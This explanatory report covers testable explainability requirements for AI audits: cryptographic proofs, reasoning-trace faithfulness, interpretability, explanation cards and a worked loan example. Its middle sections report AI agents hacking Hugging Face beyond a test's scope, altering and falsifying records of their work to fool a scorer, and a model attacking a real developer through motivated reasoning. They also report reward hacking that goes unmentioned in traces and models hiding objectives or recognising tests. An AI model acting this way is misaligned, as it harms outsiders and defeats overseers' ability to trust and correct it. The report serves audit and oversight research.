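Investigators who work on site may still be unable to investigate thoroughly. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers conducted the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation was limited to seven agreed questions, that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

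Zero-knowledge proofs could meet part of the objection about secrecy. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank publishes a cryptographic commitment that ties it to one model. For each decision, the bank supplies a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the explanation correctly from that model. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number, so neither controls the variations that LIME generates. For small neural networks, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds.

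ExpProof also has a version for applicants so far from the boundary that ordinary LIME may give every feature a weight of zero. This version first searches for a nearby input with a different decision and explains that one. Its proofs took nearly five minutes. Neither version helps if the bank has trained the model to produce misleading explanations. The bank and its customers must also agree on the method and settings beforehand, because proof that the bank followed a procedure is of little use if the bank could choose the procedure.

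Other schemes use cryptography to prove that a secret model is accurate or fair, but the proof may not apply to new data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined nine published schemes in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* and found six at least partly vulnerable when the provider knows the audit data in advance. In one experiment, a model passed with a valid proof of over 99 per cent accuracy on the audit data but was less than 30 per cent accurate on new data of the same kind. Luck and colleagues propose testing each model on fresh data that are independent of both the model and its training data.

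Proving how a provider trained a model is substantially harder than proving what the model outputs, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that even proofs about outputs still take too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters. It proposes running the model inside secure hardware that can attest to outsiders which model ran and under what conditions. This takes less computation, but the auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

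## Explanations of large language models in audits

Proof of which language model ran doesn't tell an auditor why it gave a particular answer. Unlike the loan formula, a language model will reply if someone asks it why, and many models write out pages of reasoning before they answer. Researchers also study models' internal computations, and people now call all of these things explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues list written reasoning and analyses of internal computations among post-hoc explanation methods, alongside feature attribution and counterfactuals. In their count of machine learning papers, 31 per cent were about explaining models through concepts, 19 per cent were about mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations), and 18 per cent were about feature attribution and heat maps. A provider could therefore answer a rule written with feature attributions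 in mind by supplying a very different kind of explanation.

### Self-reports, reasoning traces and internal analyses

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and approves or refuses it. The policy still forbids using the applicant's district. The model refuses an applicant from the district that the old formula penalised, and the auditor collects three accounts of the refusal.

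The auditor asks the model why it refused the application, and the model answers that the applicant had too much debt. This is a self-report. The model generates it after the decision, in the same way as any other text, and has no log of its earlier computation to consult. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text the model generated while working towards the decision. In this case, it lists the debt as two and a half times the savings and recommends refusal. Researchers also examine the model's internals and find a pattern of activity that usually accompanies the names of poor districts. When they suppress this pattern, the model approves the application.

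| Account | Claim it could support in an audit | Test of its faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The model can state a rule or judge a described action correctly | Compare the answer with what the model does when the situation changes |
| Reasoning trace | A certain consideration came up while the model was working on this case | Plant something that changes the answer and see whether the trace mentions it, or edit the trace and see whether the answer changes |
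| Internal analysis | A certain internal pattern contributes to the output | Suppress or strengthen the pattern and see whether the output changes as predicted |

Internal analyses need the most explaining. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and a single number rarely corresponds to one idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations *x* as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

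$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each *dᵢ* is a feature, *fᵢ(x)* is how strongly it is present, and *b* is a constant. For any text, nearly all the strengths are zero. These features are inside the model, unlike the loan model's features, which were inputs such as debt. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest. A circuit is a map of how features affect one another to produce the output. An auditor has reason to be cautious because the name is an interpretation of those passages and the dictionary never captures the activations completely.

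Self-reports and internal analyses can disagree even about a simple sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. But the circuit instead used one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out that the last digit was 5. Lindsey and colleagues test their circuits by changing features and checking the effect on the output, but they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

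### Whether traces mention what changed the answer

The best-known test of reasoning traces uses planted hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful trace should mention the hint. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space.

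Researchers also trained models on tasks whose flawed scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in under 2 per cent of their reasoning traces.

The models in these experiments are now old, and the percentages may be different for current ones. They still show how little an auditor can conclude from a trace that doesn't mention something. Suppose the auditor thinks it equally likely that the district did or did not affect a refusal. If traces mention the district in 25 per cent of the refusals it affects and in none of the others, the probability that it affected a refusal whose trace doesn't mention it is

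$$\frac{0.5\times 0.75}{0.5\times 0.75+0.5\times 1}\approx 0.43$$

So reading the trace has lowered the auditor's probability only from 50 to 43 per cent. With a mention rate of 2 per cent, it would hardly change.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case against treating traces as explanations. A language model computes along many paths at once, while a trace is a single sequence of sentences, so it can describe only part of the computation. Models also correct mistakes without mentioning it in the trace. If a trace contains a wrong intermediate figure and still ends with the right answer, the answer can't have come from the steps as written. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that about a quarter treated it as a way to interpret the model. They would still use traces, but want people to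 verify them with experiments before relying on them where mistakes would have serious consequences.

Their argument does rule out using a trace as a complete account of the computation, but few audit criteria require one. An auditor checking whether an agent had registered that an action was forbidden may need only one sentence of the trace, provided the trace contains that sentence.

### A model with a hidden objective

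Testing explanations one at a time doesn't show whether any of them helps an auditor find a fault that nobody has described. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) staged an audit to test this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that grades the answers. Marks and colleagues trained a model to give whatever answers reward models grade highly, even where the grading is mistaken. Its training documents described 52 invented grading mistakes, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it not to reveal this objective, so auditors were unlikely to discover it just by asking.

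Four teams who knew nothing about the objective had up to three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches through the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

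This is encouraging for internal analysis, but we can't tell from the exercise how much internal analysis contributed to the success. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and the data contained documents that described the grading mistakes in plain language. A real fault may leave no such documents. The sample of four teams is also tiny. If exactly one team had been bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access.

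Later work has made self-reports and internal analyses harder to distinguish. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Activation Oracles, which were introduced in December 2025 and are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. One use the researchers tested was uncovering misalignment (unwanted goals or behaviour) that a model had acquired in later training. An oracle's answer reads like a self-report but is based on internal evidence. An auditor would need to test the oracle on models with known faults before relying on its answers about a model whose faults are unknown.

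### How METR inferred a motive

Unlike in the hidden-objective exercise, the investigators who went to OpenAI's offices after its agents attacked Hugging Face had no known right answer to check their conclusions against. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools. These agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

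The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning trace. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another on an unsanctioned message board.

The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers when they broke into a site to reach records of the test, so stealing answers, the obvious motive, does not explain the break-in. Many were confident that their tasks were impossible to solve by the permitted route. Their traces and messages show that they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. An investigator who looked only at the agents' actions and OpenAI's real configuration would have struggled to see why they kept looking for something else when they had correct answers.

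Both the agents' actions and their writing therefore support the conclusion about motive. Some of METR's other findings depend much more on the agents' own words. METR says the agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their "peers". The test's instructions show that the agents had been told to use only one route, but not that they were thinking of this when they joined.

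Many agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their work. METR reports that in the cases it saw, the reasons the agents wrote down always concerned the automated scorer and never people. METR rightly limits this finding to written reasoning, because the hint experiments mean we can't assume that agents write down all their motives.

There is some reason to think the traces were candid. The agents didn't seem interested in manipulating their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it, and one wrote "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR isn't sure why they assumed this, but suggests that OpenAI's practice of trying not to train on reasoning traces may have contributed. If a developer rewards or punishes what a model writes in its trace, the trace may come to reflect what gets a good score.

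Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the investigators left much of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran the same model. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary didn't state explicitly that an agent's conduct was plainly deceptive. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but couldn't rule them out.

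The people also mistook a name that kept appearing in the traces for a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it belonged to an agent. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some falsified records of actions, although every case METR found was a small and obvious test.

Outsiders can check even less. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the traces, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. OpenAI's own report on the incident contains essentially none, which Mowshowitz (2026) complained about in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. Anyone who relies on a conclusion about motive trusts the investigators' choice of excerpts, and to some extent GPT-5.6 Sol's.

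### Stated judgement and conduct in the UK institute's replay

METR couldn't query the main model involved in the attack, so it couldn't check what that model would have done in slightly different circumstances. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could do this after an incident of its own. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

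Mythos 5 had called the developer a "persona", as though the test's designers had invented them. If this mistake explained the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident. They started from the summary of earlier work that a long-running agent uses as its memory, taken just before a key step in the attack. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test.

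From each version of the summary, they let the model continue its task in a simulation with no internet access and, separately, asked it directly about the developer and the limits of the test. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from 0 to 16 additions.

After about four additions, the model began to say, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every one of 25 runs, so the true rate is probably above 86 per cent. (Preparing for an attack counted as continuing it.) It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

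An auditor who had only asked Mythos 5 about the situation would have got the right answers but drawn the wrong conclusion about the model's conduct. It is less clear that the model acted against its own judgement, because the answers and the attacks came from separate runs, and a direct question draws more attention to harm than a half-finished task does. The self-reports show only that the model could judge correctly when prompted. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to details of the training.

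Self-reports also vary with the wording of the question. In the main comparison, six of seven models frequently attacked when they had said that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap between answers and conduct was clear in only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). An auditor who asked the first question could therefore report twice as many inconsistent models as one who asked the second.

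Järviniemi and colleagues then looked at why Mythos 5 so often concluded that the developer was simulated. They counted how often each of 15 kinds of bad argument appeared in the models' answers. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was fake, though many human programmers keep one. In 12 per cent, it cited the date, 2026, as if it must be made up. Every bad argument they found favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. They take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which a model's arguments are shaped by the conclusion that allows it to continue the task.

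The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer was real and arguments for that conclusion were much more likely to be sound. Two other results are stronger evidence. Mythos 5 gave bad arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also called the developer simulated more often as the task went on, without new evidence for this. Most of this analysis used answers to questions. The researchers found similar bad inferences in the reasoning traces, but describe that part as preliminary.

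In runs where models attacked, 11 to 57 per cent of the traces, depending on the model, mentioned possible harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues read the remaining runs as showing a potential lack of caution. That may be right, but they infer it only from the absence of any mention of harm.

### What imperfect traces can add

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, several times each. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test. When a model didn't complete an attack, they used the traces to classify why it held back.

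| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in the traces for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
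| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code, so an auditor who counted only those attempts would rate them equally. But GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders, which Opus 5.5 never did. According to the traces, GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it had met or expected practical obstacles. This suggests it might attack if the obstacles were smaller, and an auditor could test that by reducing them. The test is worth running even if the traces aren't fully faithful.

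Traces can also cast doubt on a favourable result. The newer Anthropic models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they suggested far more often in their traces that they might be in a test of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They may have behaved well because they recognised the test, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its traces that its tools' results were fabricated, which makes its 32 per cent figure hard to interpret too.

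Here too, traces and self-reports differed. Only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's traces mentioned that the task might be an alignment test, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the task was for, the model answered 45 per cent of the time that it was at least partly an alignment test. Perhaps the model had recognised the test without writing it down, or perhaps the question prompted the idea; neither the traces nor the self-reports can show which. Opus 5 made the classifications, ran the simulations and was one of the models under test.

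The strongest reason to expect traces to be informative in cases like these is that agents need them. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that a model needs to reach it. A model can take a professor's hint without mentioning it, but carrying out a long series of actions without writing down its plans would be much harder. The low figures from the hint experiments may therefore understate how much an agent's trace reveals.

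Even a low rate of disclosure can be enough if there are many traces to read. Suppose the district affected ten of the lender's refusals, and each trace independently has a 25 per cent chance of mentioning it. The chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.75^{10}\approx 0.94$$

At a rate of 2 per cent, it would be only 18 per cent. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a model that has learned to leave something out may leave it out every time.

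Motivated reasoning poses a different danger, since the trace mentions the action but describes it as harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's assessment that its monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning justified it. A reader therefore has to check the trace's claims against the facts of the case. This would have been harder in the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 than in AISI's. According to Anthropic, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that, besides using the traces, Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts, questioned the models out of context and analysed their activations.

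Järviniemi and colleagues say that it is unclear how to verify traces and answers from the model under investigation, and that they couldn't have understood the incident without the traces. Both statements are compatible with using traces mainly to decide what to test. If a single trace from the lender's model mentions the applicant's district, the auditor should submit pairs of applications that differ only in the district. The auditor should submit these pairs even if no trace mentions the district, because the policy forbids using it.

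## Replacing the word with requirements that can be tested

An auditor knows more or less how to test a rule that forbids using an applicant's district, but not one that says "the loan system shall be explainable." Researchers have proposed several remedies. Some would have the rule state what the auditor must find out. Others would document explanations better, define mathematically what makes an explanation correct, or agree on terms. Two critics would rather avoid post-hoc explanations where possible. Each remedy fixes a different fault, so a lender may need more than one.

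### Asking a question that evidence can answer

The most modest remedy is to replace the word "explainability" with a question, the evidence that would answer it and a test. Waltersdorfer and colleagues build their definition of auditability around concrete questions. In one of their cases, a platform held health data for several small companies. One audit question was whether the platform had checked users' consent when it collected their data, and the evidence was the recorded result of each check. A natural test would be whether all the data have such a result. In both of the paper's cases, the researchers had to revise the audit questions repeatedly before settling on them.

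A lender could be required to show that refused applicants would have got the loan if they had followed the advice in their letters. An auditor could change the applications as the letters advise, run them through the system again, and check that at least 99 per cent are approved. Two auditors would then be checking the same thing. But the lender could still pass if its advice was accurate and applicants misunderstood it.

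### Fact sheets and explanation cards

Better documentation could prevent some misunderstandings. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, proposed that every explanation method should come with a description under five headings:

- functional requirements, such as the models and data the method works with and the assumptions it makes
- operational requirements, such as the intended audience and what readers need to know already
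- usability, including accuracy and brevity
- safety, including how much the explanations reveal about the model or its training data
- validation, meaning the user studies or experiments that tested the method

Sokol and Flach also want each sheet to make clear whether it describes the method in theory or the software that implements it. This matters to an auditor who relies on closest counterfactuals, because some tools return any nearby input that changes the decision, even if it isn't the closest.

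A fact sheet describes a method in general, so an applicant can't learn from it that a particular explanation is fragile. Haufe and colleagues count fact sheets among several frameworks that are too abstract to give concrete rules for a specific use.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a card to each explanation. The provider must work out and write down what the reader can safely conclude. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that being two years older won't matter. She may also assume that the same advice would work for people like her.

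Günther and colleagues turn these assumptions into three conditions. Let *f(x)* be the model's score, *t* the pass mark, *x₀* the applicant and *x_C* the counterfactual. In its simplest form, monotonicity in feature *j* means that going further in that direction never undoes the approval:

$$f(x_C+\lambda e_j)\ge t \quad\text{for all } \lambda\ge 0$$

where *eⱼ* stands for one unit of the feature. The counterfactual is stable if there is a box around it, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, in which the model approves everyone. It is stable around the input if there is a box around the applicant in which the model refuses everyone but would approve them after the same change:

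$$f(x)<t\le f\bigl(x+(x_C-x_0)\bigr)$$

They prove that, for continuous scoring functions, a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative, even if it is monotonic. By their test, it doesn't narrow down how the model might treat a random sample of other people. Either kind of stability makes it informative.

The loan model shows why stability matters. Paying off $7,000 of debt gives the refused applicant a score of exactly 10, so the advice is true, but after any fall in income or savings the applicant would be refused again. Using the $4,000 of savings for part of that payment, for example, would lower the score to 8.8. Paying off $8,000 gives a score of 10.4, which is high enough for approval even if income fell by $1,000 and savings by $600.

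When features can take any value, a closest counterfactual lies on the edge of the approved region, so it can't be stable. But the closest one in straight-line distance is the most useful to an auditor of a linear model, because it shows the direction of the weights. The applicant needs a stable counterfactual, and so needs a different one from the auditor, even though the model is the same.

In Günther and colleagues' sample card, a decision tree trained on the South German Credit dataset has refused an applicant with no savings. The card's advice is to open a savings account and deposit 100 DM (Deutsche Marks). The advice holds for savings above 100 DM as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. According to the card, the same refusal and advice apply to similar applicants under 26.5 years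 old who have no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings.

This is far more useful than the advice alone, and the warning about checking accounts might prompt an auditor to ask why someone should be refused a loan for opening one. The remark about housing does not show that the tree ignores housing for everyone, because the researchers derived the card's ranges from the branches that apply to this applicant.

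### What the SHAP card adds

Günther and colleagues designed a second card for a doctor checking a model's prediction of heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. If a plot of many patients' SHAP values for age rises from 43 to 53, the doctor may infer that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient at an older age. In one of their examples, the plot rose with age while the patient's predicted risk fell. Changing the age also changed the SHAP values of other features, which the plot for age did not show.

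The card therefore plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients and adds two dotted lines marking the largest and smallest changes in prediction when only age varies. The doctor can use the plot as a rough guide to how the model responds to a change in age only if the lines are close together.

The lines stay close if the model is nearly additive among these patients, meaning that its output is close to a sum of separate effects, one per feature. The loan score is exactly additive. For other models, each feature's SHAP value has some variance among patients who have the same value of that feature. If *ε* is the largest average variance for any feature, an additive model fits with a mean squared error of at most *d*²*ε*, where *d* is the number of features. With ten features and an *ε* of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, or a typical error of up to 0.1 in the score.

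The dotted lines come from 50 patients, so another patient with similar features could fall outside them. The SHAP card is also much more technical than the loan card, as Günther and colleagues acknowledge.

The paper does not test either card on users. It cites an earlier study in which lay people found counterfactuals with ranges easier to understand than those with single points. That result is encouraging for the loan card but not for the SHAP card.

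### Who checks the card

Providers would write the cards, so an applicant with a card still has to trust the bank. But the claims on a card are definite, so an auditor can refute one by finding a refused application in the range where approval is supposed to be guaranteed. If 299 randomly chosen applications from that range are all approved, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent would be refused.

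A provider can read exact ranges off a decision tree, which is partly why Günther and colleagues chose trees for their loan card. With a more complex model, such as a large neural network, the provider may have to estimate the range by sampling, and should then state a failure rate instead of promising approval. Sometimes the range will be too small to help anyone. Günther and colleagues accept that a card can't make every explanation useful, and say it is meant to reveal such cases. A lender whose model produces many useless cards would have a reason to choose a simpler model.

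### Defining a correct explanation for each use

A card makes clear what someone can conclude from an explanation, but it may still be the wrong explanation for the purpose. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start with the purpose. They propose six steps:

1. Find out what information a particular group of people needs.
2. State that need as a formal problem.
3. Design a method to solve it.
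4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on data for which the right answer is known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

For the fifth step, researchers can create data for which they already know the correct explanation. One group added artificial lesions to real brain scans, so they knew which parts of each image an explanation should mark. Such tests can expose a bad method, but they can't cover every case that arises in practice.

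The second step is the most useful to an auditor and also the hardest to check. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove a formula captures what people wanted. Suppose applicants ask what they should do to get a loan, and the lender formalises this as the smallest change in dollars. The answer may be to pay off $7,000 at once, when most applicants would find it easier to earn a little more. The calculation would be correct, but it would solve the wrong problem. Haufe and colleagues suggest writing the formal version together with the people who have the need, in panels that include several professions.

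Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a five-point checklist, which they wrote for research papers. It also works quite well on the loan card:

| Checklist point | How the loan card does |
|---|---|
| Clear definition | Well: the three conditions have mathematical definitions |
| Falsifiable claims | Well: one refusal within the promised range refutes a card |
| Faithfulness | Well for decision trees, but harder to establish for complex models |
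| Practical application | Fairly well: it is for refusal letters, though the example uses a public dataset |
| Evaluation in context | Not yet: no applicants have tried it |

By contrast, "the loan system shall be explainable" fails at the first point, and without a definition nobody can test the rest.

Moshkovitz and colleagues don't expect every evaluation to involve people, because user studies are expensive. They suggest using automatic measures already validated against people's performance on the task. For example, auditors could use the length of a lender's letters to measure clarity, but only if a study with applicants had shown that shorter letters are clearer. In the researchers' survey, 52.9 per cent of respondents had chosen their explanation method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only 29.4 per cent because rigorous research supported it.

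### Agreeing on vocabulary

Separate definitions for each use could leave auditors with dozens of unrelated terms. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four existing definitions and combines them into one, in the hope that standards bodies will adopt it. Under this definition, an explanation is information that helps a representative member of some group understand a certain matter, in a certain context and for a certain goal. A system is explainable if it has the means to produce such explanations about itself or another system. In the paper's example, a smart-home app explains why the coffee machine ignored an order.

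After working through a set of requirements and two traffic scenarios, they also require the information to be "provably correct" and to measurably improve understanding. A false refusal letter would therefore not count as an explanation.

The definition is most useful as a template, because a lender that has to name the group, the matter, the context and the goal can't just say "explainable". But the definition sets no minimum standard, and "measurably" would allow a very small improvement. Leue and colleagues require explanations to follow from provably correct models of the system and its context, though they acknowledge that a model of the context is always simplified. "Provably correct" may be too strict a requirement for many models.

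Leue and colleagues also separate explainability from understandability, comprehensibility and interpretability. For example, an interpretable system can "provide meaning in understandable terms", while an explainable one can provide information that helps someone understand it. It's hard to see how an auditor would test for these differently. Leue and colleagues say their analysis is qualitative and may have missed some of the literature, so this is a proposal for a standard, not evidence of agreement.

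### Using a readable model

If explanations of black boxes need this much repair, lenders might do better to avoid black boxes. Rudin makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be a readable version of the model, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the reader can't tell which. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 per cent.

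An explanation can match a model's predictions but misdescribe how the model makes them. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A second model could reproduce most of those predictions with a rule based on race, although the first model never uses race. Rudin would call such a rule a summary of the predictions, not an explanation.

This argument works against explanations that imitate the whole model, but not against all explanations. "Paying off $7,000 would have been enough" is fully true of the refused applicant without copying the model. Rudin's point that explanations leave out too much does apply here, since the statement can be true even while the lender penalises applicants from a particular district.

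Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models are less accurate. On structured data with meaningful features, as in lending, Rudin finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms were within 1 per cent of each other on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy much more than the choice of algorithm did.

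Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the tool that ProPublica examined. It is about as accurate as a three-rule model that predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. COMPAS uses over 130 factors. If staff enter each factor wrongly 1 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, at least 73 per cent of forms contain an error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

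Anyone who reads the three rules can see that one of them treats men differently from women. A readable model may be unfair, but an auditor can quickly find the unfair part. The auditor still needs access, and Rudin sees profit as the main obstacle, because companies that charge for each prediction can't easily charge for three rules.

Haufe and colleagues object that people can misread even a simple model if they don't know how its inputs are related. For example, a linear model might use immigration status only to cancel an error in another score. They grant that a model with few features leaves less to investigate. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer readable models where feasible but say that many modern models, including large language models, have no known readable equivalent. The case for readable models is therefore strong for the lender's formula but much weaker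 if the lender wants a language model to read applicants' letters.

### Testing the goal directly

Krishnan would ask why the lender wanted explanations. According to *Against Interpretability*, people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. Treating it as the goal mistakes one possible solution for the problem and hides other solutions. Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of an output from its justification. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the argument, Krishnan compares a causal account of a neural network to a person describing their neurons when asked for their reasons.

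If the goal is equal treatment, an auditor can compare outcomes. In their study of automated credit pricing, Gillis and Spiess note that forbidding certain inputs doesn't guarantee equal prices and can widen the gap between groups. But an automated rule gives reproducible prices, so they propose a framework for regulators to test the rule before anyone borrows and to compare lenders.

That would be a better way to find discrimination than reading refusal letters, but it wouldn't tell refused applicants anything. They may want to challenge the decision or improve their next application, and EU law often entitles them to an explanation. Giving them one is much of the requirement's purpose. Krishnan concedes that the paper doesn't make a decisive case for abandoning the concept, but its advice still helps in deciding which requirements need an explanation and which need only a test.

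### Rewriting the loan requirement

Suppose the lender with the three-feature formula replaces "the loan system shall be explainable" with five clauses:

1. Each refusal letter tells the applicant one change that would lead to approval, and how far their other figures could move without undoing it. The advice must hold for six months, for at least 99 per cent of applications within the stated range. The auditor picks 299 letters and submits one random application from the range in each, and all of them must succeed.
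2. Each letter tells the applicant which feature lowered their score most, compared with the average approved applicant of the previous calendar year. The lender calculates this as the weight times the difference, and every letter must name the right feature. The auditor recalculates it for all the letters.
3. Loan officers receive the formula and some worked examples, so that they can tell how the system will treat an application. The auditor gives a random sample of officers 20 applications each, half of which the system would approve. Each officer must predict at least 18 decisions correctly.
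4. The regulator receives a list of every input that can affect a score, and the applicant's district may not be on it. Changing any other input must leave the score exactly the same. The auditor submits pairs that differ only in an unlisted input, or reads the model.
5. For later auditors who need to know how the lender reached a decision, the lender keeps the inputs, model version, reference averages, letter and any change made by an officer. The auditor reruns 299 logged decisions, and every decision and letter must come out the same.

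The numbers are illustrative, but they affect how hard each test is to pass. Someone who guessed in the third test would pass about once in 5,000 attempts, so it does measure understanding. The first test is harsh, because a lender whose advice held 99.9 per cent of the time would meet the 99 per cent threshold but still fail about one time in four. A larger sample with a few permitted failures would be fairer but would take more work.

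An outside auditor could verify all five clauses, but the access needed varies by clause. The table also gives the findings for two lenders from earlier examples. One has a secret district penalty and gives accurate advice, and the other gives its staff the formula but sends applicants only the word "refused". Both are assumed to keep full records.

| Clause | Access the auditor needs | Secret penalty | "Refused" only |
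|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | Letters, and decisions on test applications | Pass | Fail |
| 2. Main reason | Letters, applications, weights and reference averages | Pass | Fail |
| 3. Officers | Officers, and decisions on test applications | Probably pass | Pass |
| 4. Inputs | Scores for test pairs, or the model | Fail | Pass |
| 5. Records | Logs and archived models | Pass | Pass |

The pass on the second clause reveals a weakness in its wording. Suppose the average approved applicant scores 14. A refused resident of the district scores less than 11 before the penalty, and so is more than 3 points below that average on income, savings and debt combined. At least one of those three must account for more than 1 point of the shortfall, so the district is never the main reason. An auditor would be unlikely to find this gap if the rule required only that the system be "explainable". If the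 clause required a list of every feature that lowered the score, the letters would have to mention the district.

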